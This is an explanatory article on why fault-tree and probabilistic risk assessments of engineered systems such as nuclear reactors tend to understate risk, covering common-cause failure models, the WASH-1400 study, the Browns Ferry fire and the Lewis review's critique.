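# Underestimation in fault-tree and probabilistic risk assessments of engineered systems

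## How fault trees and event trees produce an accident probability

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the chance of a rare accident in an engineered system such as a nuclear reactor or a spacecraft. Analysts list the ways the system can fail, estimate the probability of each component failure, and combine those probabilities into an overall risk. Critics argue that the resulting estimates are too low. Their criticism also matters outside engineering, because some people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe similarly, by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps.

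### Why analysts can't just count accidents

Insurers can estimate how often cars crash by counting crashes, but reactor accidents are too rare for that. By 1975, American commercial reactors of the standard water-cooled types had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a core melting, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. That record barely distinguishes between very different accident rates. A run of 200 reactor-years without a melt would happen about 82% of the time if the true rate were one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, and 99% of the time if it were one in 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the higher rate means a meltdown about every ten years, while the lower one means a meltdown about every 200.

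A plant has thousands of components, such as pumps and valves, and they stick, leak and fail to start often enough for maintenance records to yield a usable failure rate. Similar pumps also run in coal-fired power stations and chemical works, and most of the failure data in WASH-1400 came from that wider industrial experience. Analysts can therefore estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into common ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates this with a coin. Probably nobody has ever seen fifty heads in a row, but anyone who knows the odds of a single flip can calculate the chance, which is about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. This calculation, however, depends on one flip having no effect on the next.

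### A reactor with three backup cooling trains

A hypothetical nuclear plant loses grid power about once in ten years. Its reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying, so pumps must keep supplying water to cool it. The plant has three backup cooling trains, each with its own pump, valves and power supply. Any one of them can cool the core alone, which engineers call redundancy. In this example, each train fails one time in 100 when needed.

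An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, here the loss of grid power. A line runs from left to right and forks at each safeguard, upwards for success and downwards for failure. The first fork is for train A. If train A starts, the core is safe and the branch ends. If it fails, the line continues to a fork for train B, and if that fails too, to a fork for train C. The tree has four endings, and the core is damaged only in the lowest, where all three trains fail.

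A tree with every fork drawn in would have eight endings, but once train A is cooling the core, the forks for the other trains can be left out. Analysts also prune for physical reasons. In a worked example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a large pipe bursts, and the tree then forks for electric power, emergency cooling, the systems that remove radioactive material from the air, and the containment building, which gives sixteen possible sequences. None of the later systems can run without electricity, so cutting the forks that follow a power failure removes about half of the sequences.

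The event tree needs a probability at each fork, and a fault tree supplies it. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to whatever would cause it. At the top, write "train A delivers no water when the plant calls on it". Underneath go the things that would be enough to bring that about, with some made-up probabilities:

- the pump fails to start (0.004)
- the main valve sticks shut (0.003)
- a technician left a valve closed after maintenance (0.002)
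- the pump has no electricity (0.001)

Any one of these faults is enough, so they meet in an OR gate, where the output fault occurs if at least one input fault occurs. For rare failures, the analyst adds the input probabilities, which gives 0.010, the one in 100 assumed above. If the four faults are independent, the exact answer is 0.00997, because addition counts twice the occasions when two faults coincide. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard text on the method, puts the error at no more than about ten percent when each input is below 0.1. The error always makes the total slightly too high, so this shortcut doesn't explain why accident estimates come out too low.

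The electricity branch goes one level deeper. Suppose the train has a diesel generator with a small gas turbine in reserve. The pump loses power only if both fail, so the two failures are inputs to an AND gate, where the output fault occurs only if all the input faults occur. The analyst multiplies the input probabilities. If the diesel fails with probability 0.02 and the turbine with probability 0.05, the pump loses power with probability 0.001, provided the two failures are independent.

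Real fault trees run to many pages, and analysts use computers to boil them down to minimal cut sets. A cut set is any set of component failures that together cause the failure at the top. The engineering-software company PTC, in *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, gives the test for a minimal one: take away any event and the remaining ones no longer form a cut set. Train A has four minimal cut sets:

- the pump
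- the stuck valve
- the valve left closed
- the diesel together with the turbine

The pump together with the diesel would also stop the train, but that set isn't minimal, since the pump is enough by itself.

Each minimal cut set for the loss of all three trains combines one entry from A's list, one from B's and one from C's, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sets. The most likely is three pumps failing to start, with a probability of about 6 in 100 million. The probabilities of all 64 sets add up to one in a million. Every set contains at least three separate failures, which is the benefit of having three trains. A water tank that fed all three would remove this benefit, because its failure would form a minimal cut set by itself. That would be a simple case of common-cause failure, the failure of several components from one shared cause.

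Vesely and colleagues point out that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges most credible. The calculated accident probability therefore excludes any contribution from faults left off the tree.

### When multiplying is allowed

Write A, B and C for the failures of the three trains. The chance that all three fail is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

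This is the chain rule, which multiplies the probability that A fails by the share of those cases in which B also fails, and then by the share of cases with both failed in which C fails too. The rule needs no assumption about how the trains affect each other, and it extends to any number of events.

Failures are independent when one of them leaves the chance of the others unchanged. In that case P(B given A) is just P(B), P(C given A and B) is just P(C), and the rule shrinks to a product of three ordinary failure rates:

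0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one in a million each time the grid fails. If the grid fails once every ten years, the plant's core damage frequency (the expected number of accidents that damage the reactor core, per reactor per year of operation) is one in ten million.

Now put the three trains in one damp building. When train A has failed there is a fair chance that something is wrong with the building, so suppose that B then fails one time in 10, and that when both have failed C fails one time in 2. The chain rule gives

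0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000, which is 500 times worse. Each train considered alone can still fail exactly one time in 100. Maintenance logs that tracked the trains separately would look the same at both plants, and an analyst who multiplied the figures in them would report one in a million for both. The chain rule is correct in either case. The mistake is to feed it unconditional figures where it asks for conditional ones.

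Treating dependent events as independent can also make the answer too high, as Vesely and colleagues show with playing cards. When two cards are dealt from a pack, the chance of getting at least one ace is 0.149, and the chance of getting at least one king is the same. Multiplying gives 0.022 for getting an ace and a king, but the true figure is 0.012, because an ace takes one of only two places. Machinery tends to behave more like the damp building, where multiplying gives too low an answer. The handbook also describes a resistor that overheats and changes a nearby transistor's chance of failure.

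Analysts can account for dependence between faults by writing the condition into the tree. Where one fault affects another, Vesely and colleagues label the second input to the AND gate "input B given the occurrence of A" and analyse it separately. WASH-1400 did something similar in its event trees. Where the loss of one system made others useless, it assigned those others a failure probability of one, so that a single system's failure probability replaced a product of several. This often raised the predicted probability of the sequence substantially. The approach only works for dependencies that somebody has noticed.

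### The Reactor Safety Study

WASH-1400 was the first study to apply this method to a whole nuclear plant, and it began largely as an answer to a public-relations problem. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the Atomic Energy Commission's earlier attempts to estimate accident risk. The commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, published a report in 1957 on the worst accident its experts could envisage, with 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. For the probability, it had little more than a poll of experts. An update in 1965 found even worse consequences, and estimates of their probability varied widely. One contractor, with little operating data, could only put the rate of major accidents at or below one per 500 reactor-years. Another estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgment, ranged from one in 10<sup>8</sup>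 to one in 10<sup>16</sup>. The commission's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the commission didn't publish the update.

By the early 1970s a senator, antinuclear groups and the new Environmental Protection Agency were pressing the commission to justify its confidence. One tool available for this was the fault tree, which Bell Labs had devised in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study, with Saul Levine of the commission's staff running it from day to day. The study took some 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. Congress had broken up the commission by the time the study was finished, so the new safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the final report in October 1975.

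Rasmussen's team first used only fault trees. With these they could predict well whether a given system would fail, but they had trouble laying out a whole accident, in which the state of one safety system changes what the others have to do. So the team used event trees to define the accident sequences and fault trees to supply most of the probabilities. Wellock calls this combination the study's key innovation.

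The team analysed two plants in detail: Surry Unit 1 in Virginia, a pressurised water reactor, and Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, a boiling water reactor. Each was the largest of its type then about to start up. The team extended the results to the 100 reactors expected in the country by about 1980, and argued that this would overstate the risk if anything, since newer plants had to meet stricter requirements. That's plausible, but two plants are a small sample of a hundred, and the team recommended more work on how designs and sites differ.

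The team estimated a core melt probability of 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year for Surry and 3 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission averaged these to about 5 in 100,000, or one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. For 100 reactors, that is a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The summary gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, which for core melt would mean a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. The main report gave a slightly higher upper bound of 3 in 10,000. The study estimated that a core melt would most likely cause less than one death, and it put the chance of an accident killing 100 or more people at one in ten million per plant per year.

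The draft report of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000, a shockingly high figure when the customary number for decades had been one in a million. According to Wellock, Rasmussen himself had given the commissioners roughly the customary number in May 1973 for a core melt with serious health consequences, before he had done much fault-tree work. The team found that the giant pipe rupture regulators had designed against contributed only about a tenth of the risk. Most of the risk came from smaller leaks and from routine upsets, such as a loss of grid power, that the cooling or shutdown systems then failed to handle. The study that critics most often accuse of underestimation had therefore raised the accepted figure about fiftyfold, though whether that was enough has to be judged from the accident record since then.

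### Three different complaints

People who call an accident estimate "too low" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

The plainest form of underestimation is that **the central estimate is too low**. Accidents then happen more often than predicted, and enough operating experience will reveal the error. Wellock reports an extreme case from before WASH-1400, in which General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine upset at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000, so even the most optimistic of them thought the failure some forty billion times more likely than General Electric did. Rasmussen's team knew about this problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that past applications of these techniques had generally given failure estimates "so small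 as to contradict common experience". The team compared its results for individual systems with measured failure data where these existed, and found a close match. That is decent evidence for the system estimates, but it doesn't validate the core melt figure, which depends on how the systems fail together.

A separate criticism is that **the uncertainty range is too narrow**. An analyst may have the best available central estimate and still be wrong to claim an uncertainty factor of 5 when the actual factor is 50. Much of the early criticism of WASH-1400 was of this kind. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history of the episode, the reviewers praised the methodology but attacked some "indefensible" calculations and an executive summary whose "soothing tones" ignored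 the uncertainty in the probabilities. The NRC accepted the findings and disavowed the summary. Showing that a range is too narrow doesn't show that its middle is too low, but it can mean that the average is. The study assumed that its uncertain failure rates followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the high side, so a wider range around the same median means a higher average.

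Some accident probabilities were not derived from a model at all. The commission's one in a million was mostly a figure of this kind, based on a 1957 poll of experts and a rough 1973 estimate from Rasmussen that Wellock describes as more judgment than method. After an early risk calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis and relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). A badly wrong official figure from those years is evidence against fault trees only if someone used a fault tree to calculate it.

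## How one cause can disable several backups

The figure of one in a million for three backup trains holds only if no single event can disable two of them. A diagram shows the trains as separate boxes, but their pumps may come from the same factory, be serviced by the same crew, and stand in the same room.

### How parts come to fail together

Backups are usually copies of each other, so they share their flaws. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) report that all the new relays in the emergency shutdown circuit at Germany's Kahl reactor had the same defect. Their plastic coating hadn't cured properly, which kept them from springing open when the current stopped. Extra relays from the same batch would have stuck too. Engineers at the Monticello plant in the United States found a similar problem while testing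 their reactor before startup.

The same people also maintain all the copies. If a maintenance procedure contains a mistake, a crew that follows it will repeat the mistake on every copy. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, by Degonish (2026) of the power company Vistra, lists a 2009 event in which an inadequate procedure left both of a reactor's emergency diesel generators unable to start.

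Location matters because a fire or a burst pipe damages whatever is nearby. When a baggage door failed on a DC-10 airliner, the structure between the baggage hold and the cabin buckled, and the hydraulic lines ran along that structure. A Boeing 747 fared better when it hit the runway lights at San Francisco. Lewis and colleagues report that the impact disabled most of its redundant hydraulic systems, but the designers had placed them far enough apart for one to survive, and the plane landed safely.

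A harsh environment can disable all of a plant's backups, even when they are well separated. For example, debris in a river can block all the strainers on a plant's cooling water at once. Sometimes the accident itself creates the harsh environment. Inspectors in the 1970s found that some reactor buildings contained safety equipment that would be needed after a coolant pipe burst but couldn't reliably withstand the resulting steam and heat.

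These routes often combine. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from American guidance in which a pump fails because its room is humid. A steam leak caused the humidity, but it only reached the pump's controls because maintenance workers hadn't sealed the cabinet properly. If they had made the same mistake on every pump's cabinet, one leak could have stopped all the pumps.

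Some shared causes, such as a single water tank or power supply, are easy to put in a fault tree, but nobody can include every bad batch of relays or badly written procedure. For causes like these, analysts use a common-cause model to estimate, from past experience, how often similar components fail together. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, Stott, Britton and colleagues explain that analysts using such models don't have to identify and list the causes.

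### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and final versions of WASH-1400, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A worker was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the foam seal. Lewis and colleagues called it the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor up to then. The fire disabled various safety systems that were supposed to be independent of each other.

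After the reactor shut down, its fuel kept giving off heat and boiling away the water around it. To replace that water, the operators needed to keep the pressure in the reactor low, because most of their remaining pumps couldn't push water in against high pressure. They lowered the pressure by venting steam through relief valves. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire, leaving four.

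After five and a half hours those four valves failed as well, which was the most dangerous point of the accident. The operators could no longer hold the pressure down. The only pump that could still add water normally served the control rods and was too small to keep up for long. Workers repaired the valves in time, and the reactor cooled safely.

The last four valves failed together, a second common-cause failure within the first. They ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out because the operators had been using the valves often to keep the pressure down.

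The final version of WASH-1400 estimated that the fire had a one in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. Rasmussen's team treated the failure of the last four valves as random, with an average delay of five and a half hours, which implies a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. The reviewers objected that a tank of air empties for a reason and at a fairly predictable time. By the same logic, they pointed out, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one. They declined to say whether one in 300 was too high or too low, because they found few truly random elements in what had happened.

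Human error started the fire, and the staff were slow to use water on it. Earlier, someone had broken the rules on separating the cables of redundant systems, so an analyst working from the official requirements would have assumed more separation than the plant had. But the operators improvised well, and the reviewers credit them with saving the reactor. WASH-1400 mostly left such improvisation out of its estimates, which would tend to make them too high.

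According to NEI Magazine, the fire cost about $10 million directly and another $300–500 million indirectly, mostly for replacement power and lost return on the plant during the 18-month recovery. Afterward, American plants had to keep redundant safety cables at least 20 feet apart or put fire protection between them.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to include shared causes in the calculation is the beta-factor model, which Stott and colleagues trace to work by Fleming in 1975. The model splits each component's failure probability into one part for failures that affect components separately and another for failures that disable the whole group at once. The beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups.

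Take the three cooling trains again, each failing one time in 100, and suppose that beta is 0.1. Then a tenth of each train's failures are shared:

- probability of a shared failure: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- probability that a given train fails by itself: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- probability that all three fail separately: 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0000007

The total is just over 0.001, or about one in 1,000, compared with one in a million in the calculation that assumed independence. Almost all of the total comes from the first line. If the grid fails once every ten years, the core damage frequency rises from one in ten million per year to one in 10,000 per year.

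This changes what extra backups are worth:

| Number of trains | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a second train greatly reduces the risk. A third cuts the remaining risk by about 7%, and a fourth by less than a tenth of a percent. Halving beta would halve the risk, so an engineer with money for one more improvement would do much better to spend it on that, perhaps by moving a train to another building or buying one pump from a different maker.

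Even with beta at 0.01, all three trains fail together about once in 10,000 demands, which is still 100 times the independent figure. Shared failures become less likely than independent ones only when beta is below about 0.0001, a value few analysts could justify for three similar machines.

Shared causes also make it less likely that partial failures will warn operators before an accident. Lewis and colleagues note that if an accident requires several independent failures, partial failures happen much more often than the accident, so operators can learn from them. In the example with independent trains, the plant would lose exactly two trains about 300 times for every time it lost all three. With a beta of 0.1, it's about four times as likely to lose all three as to lose exactly two. A long record without double failures is therefore poor evidence that a triple failure is unlikely.

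### The alpha-factor model

That last calculation exaggerates, because the beta-factor model is all or nothing: a shared cause disables every train or it isn't a shared cause. In reality a bad repair might disable two pumps out of four. The alpha-factor model allows for this. For a group of *m* similar components, it has *m* parameters, and α<sub>k</sub> is the fraction of failure events in which exactly *k* of the components fail. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, who work on these estimates for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give the formula in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (2026):

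α<sub>k</sub> = n<sub>k</sub> / (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>m</sub>)

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of events in which *k* components failed from the same cause. The analyst only has to count failures and doesn't need to know how many times the components worked.

Suppose the records for groups of three pumps show 100 failure events. One pump failed in 95 events, two pumps failed in 3 events, and all three pumps failed in 2 events. Then α<sub>1</sub> is 0.95, α<sub>2</sub> is 0.03 and α<sub>3</sub> is 0.02.

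Calculating the probability of a triple failure requires counting failed pumps rather than events. The 100 events involved 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 failed pumps, six of them in triple failures. If a pump fails one time in 100 and the plants test all three pumps together, the probability that a shared cause disables all three is 6/107 × 0.01, or about one in 1,800.

The counting takes judgment because many events are ambiguous. Degonish lists a 2008 event in which poor maintenance stopped one of five diesel generators and left the other four somewhat degraded. Analysts scored the first generator as 1 (failed) and each of the others as 0.1. To apply this event to a plant with two generators, they consider a pair picked at random from the five. Their scores give a probability of 0.046 that both would have failed, so the event adds 0.046 of a double failure to the count. If they had scored the degraded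 generators at 0.5, it would have added 0.35.

### WASH-1400 and the square root

Rasmussen's team took shared causes seriously and printed the same thirty or so pages about them in both the main report and an appendix. But where the team had little data, it used a shortcut that became one of the most heavily criticised parts of the study. It calculated a lower bound, usually by assuming that the failures were independent, and an upper bound by assuming that they were closely linked. It then took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). Critics called this the square-root bounding method.

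Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction when they slide into the core. The team wanted to know the probability that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000.

- If the rods fail independently, the probability is 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 10<sup>−12</sup>.
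- If all the rods fail on 1% of the occasions when one does, it is 0.01 × 10<sup>−4</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup>.
- The geometric mean of these is √(10<sup>−12</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup>) = 10<sup>−9</sup>.

The team's answer was therefore one in a billion, the geometric mean of the two bounds. There was some justification for this, because the geometric mean is the median if the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution and the bounds leave equal probability in each tail.

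The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low, and saw no reason to think that the upper bound was too high by the same factor or that the distribution was lognormal. With a normal distribution, the midpoint would have been the ordinary average of the two bounds, about 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, which is 500 times higher. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had argued that the results of a risk assessment need to be accurate only to about a factor of ten, but the choice of distribution changes this result by far more.

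Adding a fourth rod lowers the independent figure to 10<sup>−16</sup>, but the linked figure stays at 10<sup>−6</sup> because the shared cause is as likely as before. The square-root method now gives 10<sup>−11</sup>, a hundred times lower than with three rods, even though the fourth rod barely changes the real risk. The method therefore partly brings back the error it was supposed to correct.

The team should have combined the models using the standard rule given in the review, which is to weight each model's estimate by the probability that the model is right and add the results. Giving equal weight to independence and to the 1% link would have produced 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. To get 10<sup>−9</sup> from the same two models, the team would have had to be 99.9% sure that the rods were independent. It's hard to see how anybody could have been that sure, especially since the team claimed some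 experimental basis for the 1%.

The team also used the square-root method for safety systems failing together in an earthquake, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. However, the reviewers thought the method drew so much criticism partly because its mathematics was unusually clear, and they didn't consider it more important to the study's conclusions than other disputed steps. They couldn't tell whether the overall core melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain its error bands were too narrow.

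Some operating experience was available to compare with the WASH-1400 estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. The commission's staff counted the stuck relays at Kahl as one complete failure of a shutdown system in 659 reactor-years, or 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. The chance that the system would be out of action when needed was therefore 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per demand. According to Lewis and colleagues, that is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate.

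A single failure is weak evidence, because the usual 90% confidence interval for a rate based on one event runs from about a twentieth of the estimate to nearly five times it, and WASH-1400's figure lies inside that range. The similar relays at Monticello make it less likely that the Kahl failure was a fluke. The comparison therefore suggests that WASH-1400 underestimated the rate by a factor of a few, though there is a real chance that its figure was not too low.

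### Programs that different people wrote

If copies share flaws, an obvious remedy is to have different people design each backup. Software is well suited to testing this because programs don't wear out and their failures come from design mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported such a test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

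Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs to the same specification, each student working separately. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and checked the answers against a reference program.

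Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on a little over 100 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

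Different students made mistakes on the same inputs without copying each other, because some inputs were harder than others. Several students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles. These comparisons are equivalent on paper but can give different answers on a computer with limited precision. Separate teams can therefore make the same mistakes if parts of the problem are easy to get wrong, and so might AI models that check one another's work.

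The experiment used one programming problem and student programmers, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Diversity still helped. In a companion study the same year, Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes and used the majority answer, and the average failure probability fell about 19-fold, a large gain but well short of what independent failures would have given.

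Nuclear plants now face this problem as they replace older controls with digital ones, because redundant channels may run the same software. Ma and colleagues report that in fiscal year 2024 the commission asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could be used to estimate how often such channels fail together. The laboratory hadn't finished that work by July 2026.

### Do current models overstate the risk?

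Analysts no longer take square roots. American plants mostly use the alpha-factor model or a similar one, and Idaho National Laboratory updates the parameters every five years from a national database of failures. A beta of 0.1 is pessimistic by these figures. For a pair of emergency diesel generators, Degonish calculates that both fail in a little under 1% of the events in which at least one fails to start. Ma and colleagues put the corresponding figure for electric pumps at about 1.1%.

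Shared failures have also become much rarer. The database records about 33 a year in American plants between 1997 and 2001, and about three a year between 2017 and 2020. Events that disabled every component in a group fell from five a year to one every two years.

The small number of shared-cause failures is good for safety but makes their probability hard to estimate. Analysts start from a general estimate, called a prior, that pools many kinds of equipment over many years, and then adjust it using the records for the component in question. If those records are thin, the result stays close to the prior. For example, diesel generators sometimes start but can't take up their load. The generators' own records put the shared fraction of these failures at about 0.1%, while the combined estimate is 0.3%. The combined estimate may be three times too high, or it may be sensibly cautious, because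 the lower figure rests on two ambiguous events, each counted as a fraction of an event.

One problem with the old prior was that it combined different types of equipment. When the researchers calculated separate priors, the values for pumps and generators were 40–70% lower than the general one. Those for valves were up to twice as high, and those for strainers were two to three times higher. The general prior had therefore overestimated the risk for some equipment and underestimated it for other equipment. The regulator's researchers plan to use the separate priors in the next update.

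Wishart and colleagues argue instead that failures caused by extreme environmental stress should be modeled as consequences of the event that started the upset. They work for the power industry's research institute and for Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, so they have some interest in lower numbers, but their point is a good one. When such stress causes a failure, the estimated chance that it disables both components of a pair is about 22%, ten times the average for all causes. Analysts pool these events with the others, and the model then applies them after any kind of upset. But debris that clogs every strainer often also forces the reactor to shut down. The pooled figure is therefore too high for an ordinary shutdown and too low for one caused by debris.

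The regulator's researchers have tried to deal with this by estimating separate alpha factors for each type of cause. But the database allows only one cause per failure, and analysts seem to investigate shared failures more thoroughly than single ones. They attributed about 438 single failures to an unknown cause, but only two shared ones. For about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates, the upper end of the range is more than 20 times the middle value, and Wishart and colleagues would drop those estimates.

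Some plants with several reactors also apply these parameters to generators or pumps at different reactors. The data come from equipment within a single reactor, where the links are probably stronger, so the result may be too high. Ma and colleagues say the laboratory plans to study this.

The most technical complaint concerns testing. In the example with 100 failure events, the plants tested all three pumps together, so a monthly test gave 12 chances a year to discover a triple failure. If they had instead tested one pump about every ten days, which engineers call staggered testing, any of those tests would have revealed a triple failure, giving about 36 chances a year. The same two triple failures would then be spread over three times as many chances, so the estimated probability would drop from one in 1,800 to one in 5,000 with no change in the failure records.

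Staggered testing is common, so models that assume simultaneous tests may overstate the risk, as Krcal and Bäckström (2014) argue in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*. They also describe how an analyst can understate the risk by using a formula adjusted for staggered testing in software that already models the date of each test, which counts the benefit of staggering twice. NASA's analysts have a further problem because the published factors reflect the testing routines of nuclear plants, which differ from those of spacecraft.

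Degonish calculated how much the assumed test schedule matters for real diesel generators, which American plants test in turn. The estimated probability that a shared cause stops both generators from starting is 3.2 in 100,000 if the failure records are assumed to come from simultaneous tests, and 1.9 in 100,000 if the tests are assumed to be staggered. Across the types of failure he studied, this choice changes the estimate by a factor of up to about 1.7. Ignoring shared causes and squaring the failure rate of one generator would give 0.5 in 100,000, about a fifth of the full probability that both fail to start.

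## Failure rates and human error rates stated with too much confidence

A beta factor gives the share of failures that are joint, but the analyst must multiply it by the failure rate of a single component. In the examples so far, that rate was exactly one in 100. Nobody knows real failure rates that precisely, and the way an analyst handles the uncertainty can change the final answer by a factor of 50.

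### Where the number for one step comes from

The best source for a failure rate is the equipment's own record. If a plant has started a pump 2,000 times and it has failed twice, one in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate. But many important components have failed once or never, which is why Rasmussen's team relied heavily on records from other industries. Lewis and colleagues defended this as the best anyone could do, because the wider data were generally better than the scanty nuclear data. They had more doubts about using the wider data for equipment that has to work during an accident. A valve's record in a chemical works is a poor guide to how it will behave in the steam from a burst coolant pipe.

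The team could use such mixed material because its results only had to be accurate to within about a factor of ten. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned in the study's appendix on failure data that the figures might be too rough for ordinary reliability work.

Where records were insufficient, engineers used their judgment. Critics objected that these figures were only opinions. The reviewers replied that opinions can be accurate when people know the subject well, as in horse racing, where the final odds match the results closely over the long run. It also helped that the team used judgment only for individual steps, never for the overall chance of a core melt. The reviewers worried more about steps nobody had experienced, such as the steel vessel around the reactor core bursting. Unlike people who set racing odds, who see the result of every race, an engineer who puts a vessel failure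 at one in a million will probably never learn whether that was right.

### Turning rough figures into a distribution

WASH-1400 gave each failure rate as a range. For a pump failing to start on demand, the range was 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. The study team treated the ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The median is then about 1 in 1,000, and the error factor, which is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, is about 3.

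A lognormal distribution suits risk assessment in some ways. A failure rate can't be negative, and engineers tend to be unsure of it by a factor of three or ten rather than by a fixed amount. The product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal, which is convenient because these assessments multiply many quantities.

But the team used the distribution for nearly everything, including data that didn't look lognormal at all. Lewis and colleagues found fitted curves with every data point on one side, and cases with too few points to tell whether any curve was suitable. They didn't think this mattered much, because none of the fits they saw was likely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three, which was within the errors the study had stated for its data.

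### What the Lewis review concluded

The reviewers' main complaint was that the error bounds on the accident probabilities were, in general, "greatly understated". They judged a factor of 5 to be too small but hadn't had time to work out a replacement.

Part of the problem was that the team sometimes derived a whole distribution from a few data points. This is reasonable if there is nothing else, but the resulting uncertainty is large and has to be carried through to the final answer. In several places the team didn't do this. For example, the square-root method replaced a huge uncertainty about the control rods with a single number, and the team also left out some of the uncertainty about how the containment building might fail.

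Applying the results to a hundred reactors added uncertainty that the team never estimated. The boiling water reactor they studied had an automatic pump trip, which cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Many other reactors didn't have one in 1975, and some still lacked it when the reviewers reported in 1978.

A range can also be too narrow because the experts consulted don't cover the full range of expert opinion. The reviewers found this problem in the study's estimates of radiation deaths, which relied on a panel of eminent doctors and biologists. For example, the study assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever the normal cancer rate. If radiation multiplies the normal rate instead, the predicted number of cancers rises by a factor of about 1.5 to 4, depending on how long the effect lasts. The reviewers thought that an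 upper limit about five times the study's estimate would cover most scholarly disagreement. This error affects the consequences of an accident rather than its probability, but a small group of engineers estimating failure rates could make the same mistake.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether WASH-1400's central probability estimates were too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions and had no way to compare the sizes of them all. Some choices biased the estimates downward, including the treatment of shared causes and the conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But the team had also inherited the regulators' habit of choosing cautious values, and it gave operators little credit for improvising, both of which raised the estimates. It raised them further by "smoothing" the results, adding to each category of radioactive release 10% of the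 probability of the neighbouring categories. For the least likely releases, this addition was far larger than the original estimate. The reviewers called the procedure "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the risk. Their report is good evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that WASH-1400 underestimated the chance of a core melt.

The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, went further than the others. He doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complicated as a reactor and be very confident that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown.

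In response, the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer regarded WASH-1400's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but they were not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision or to estimate subsystem failure rates without adequate data.

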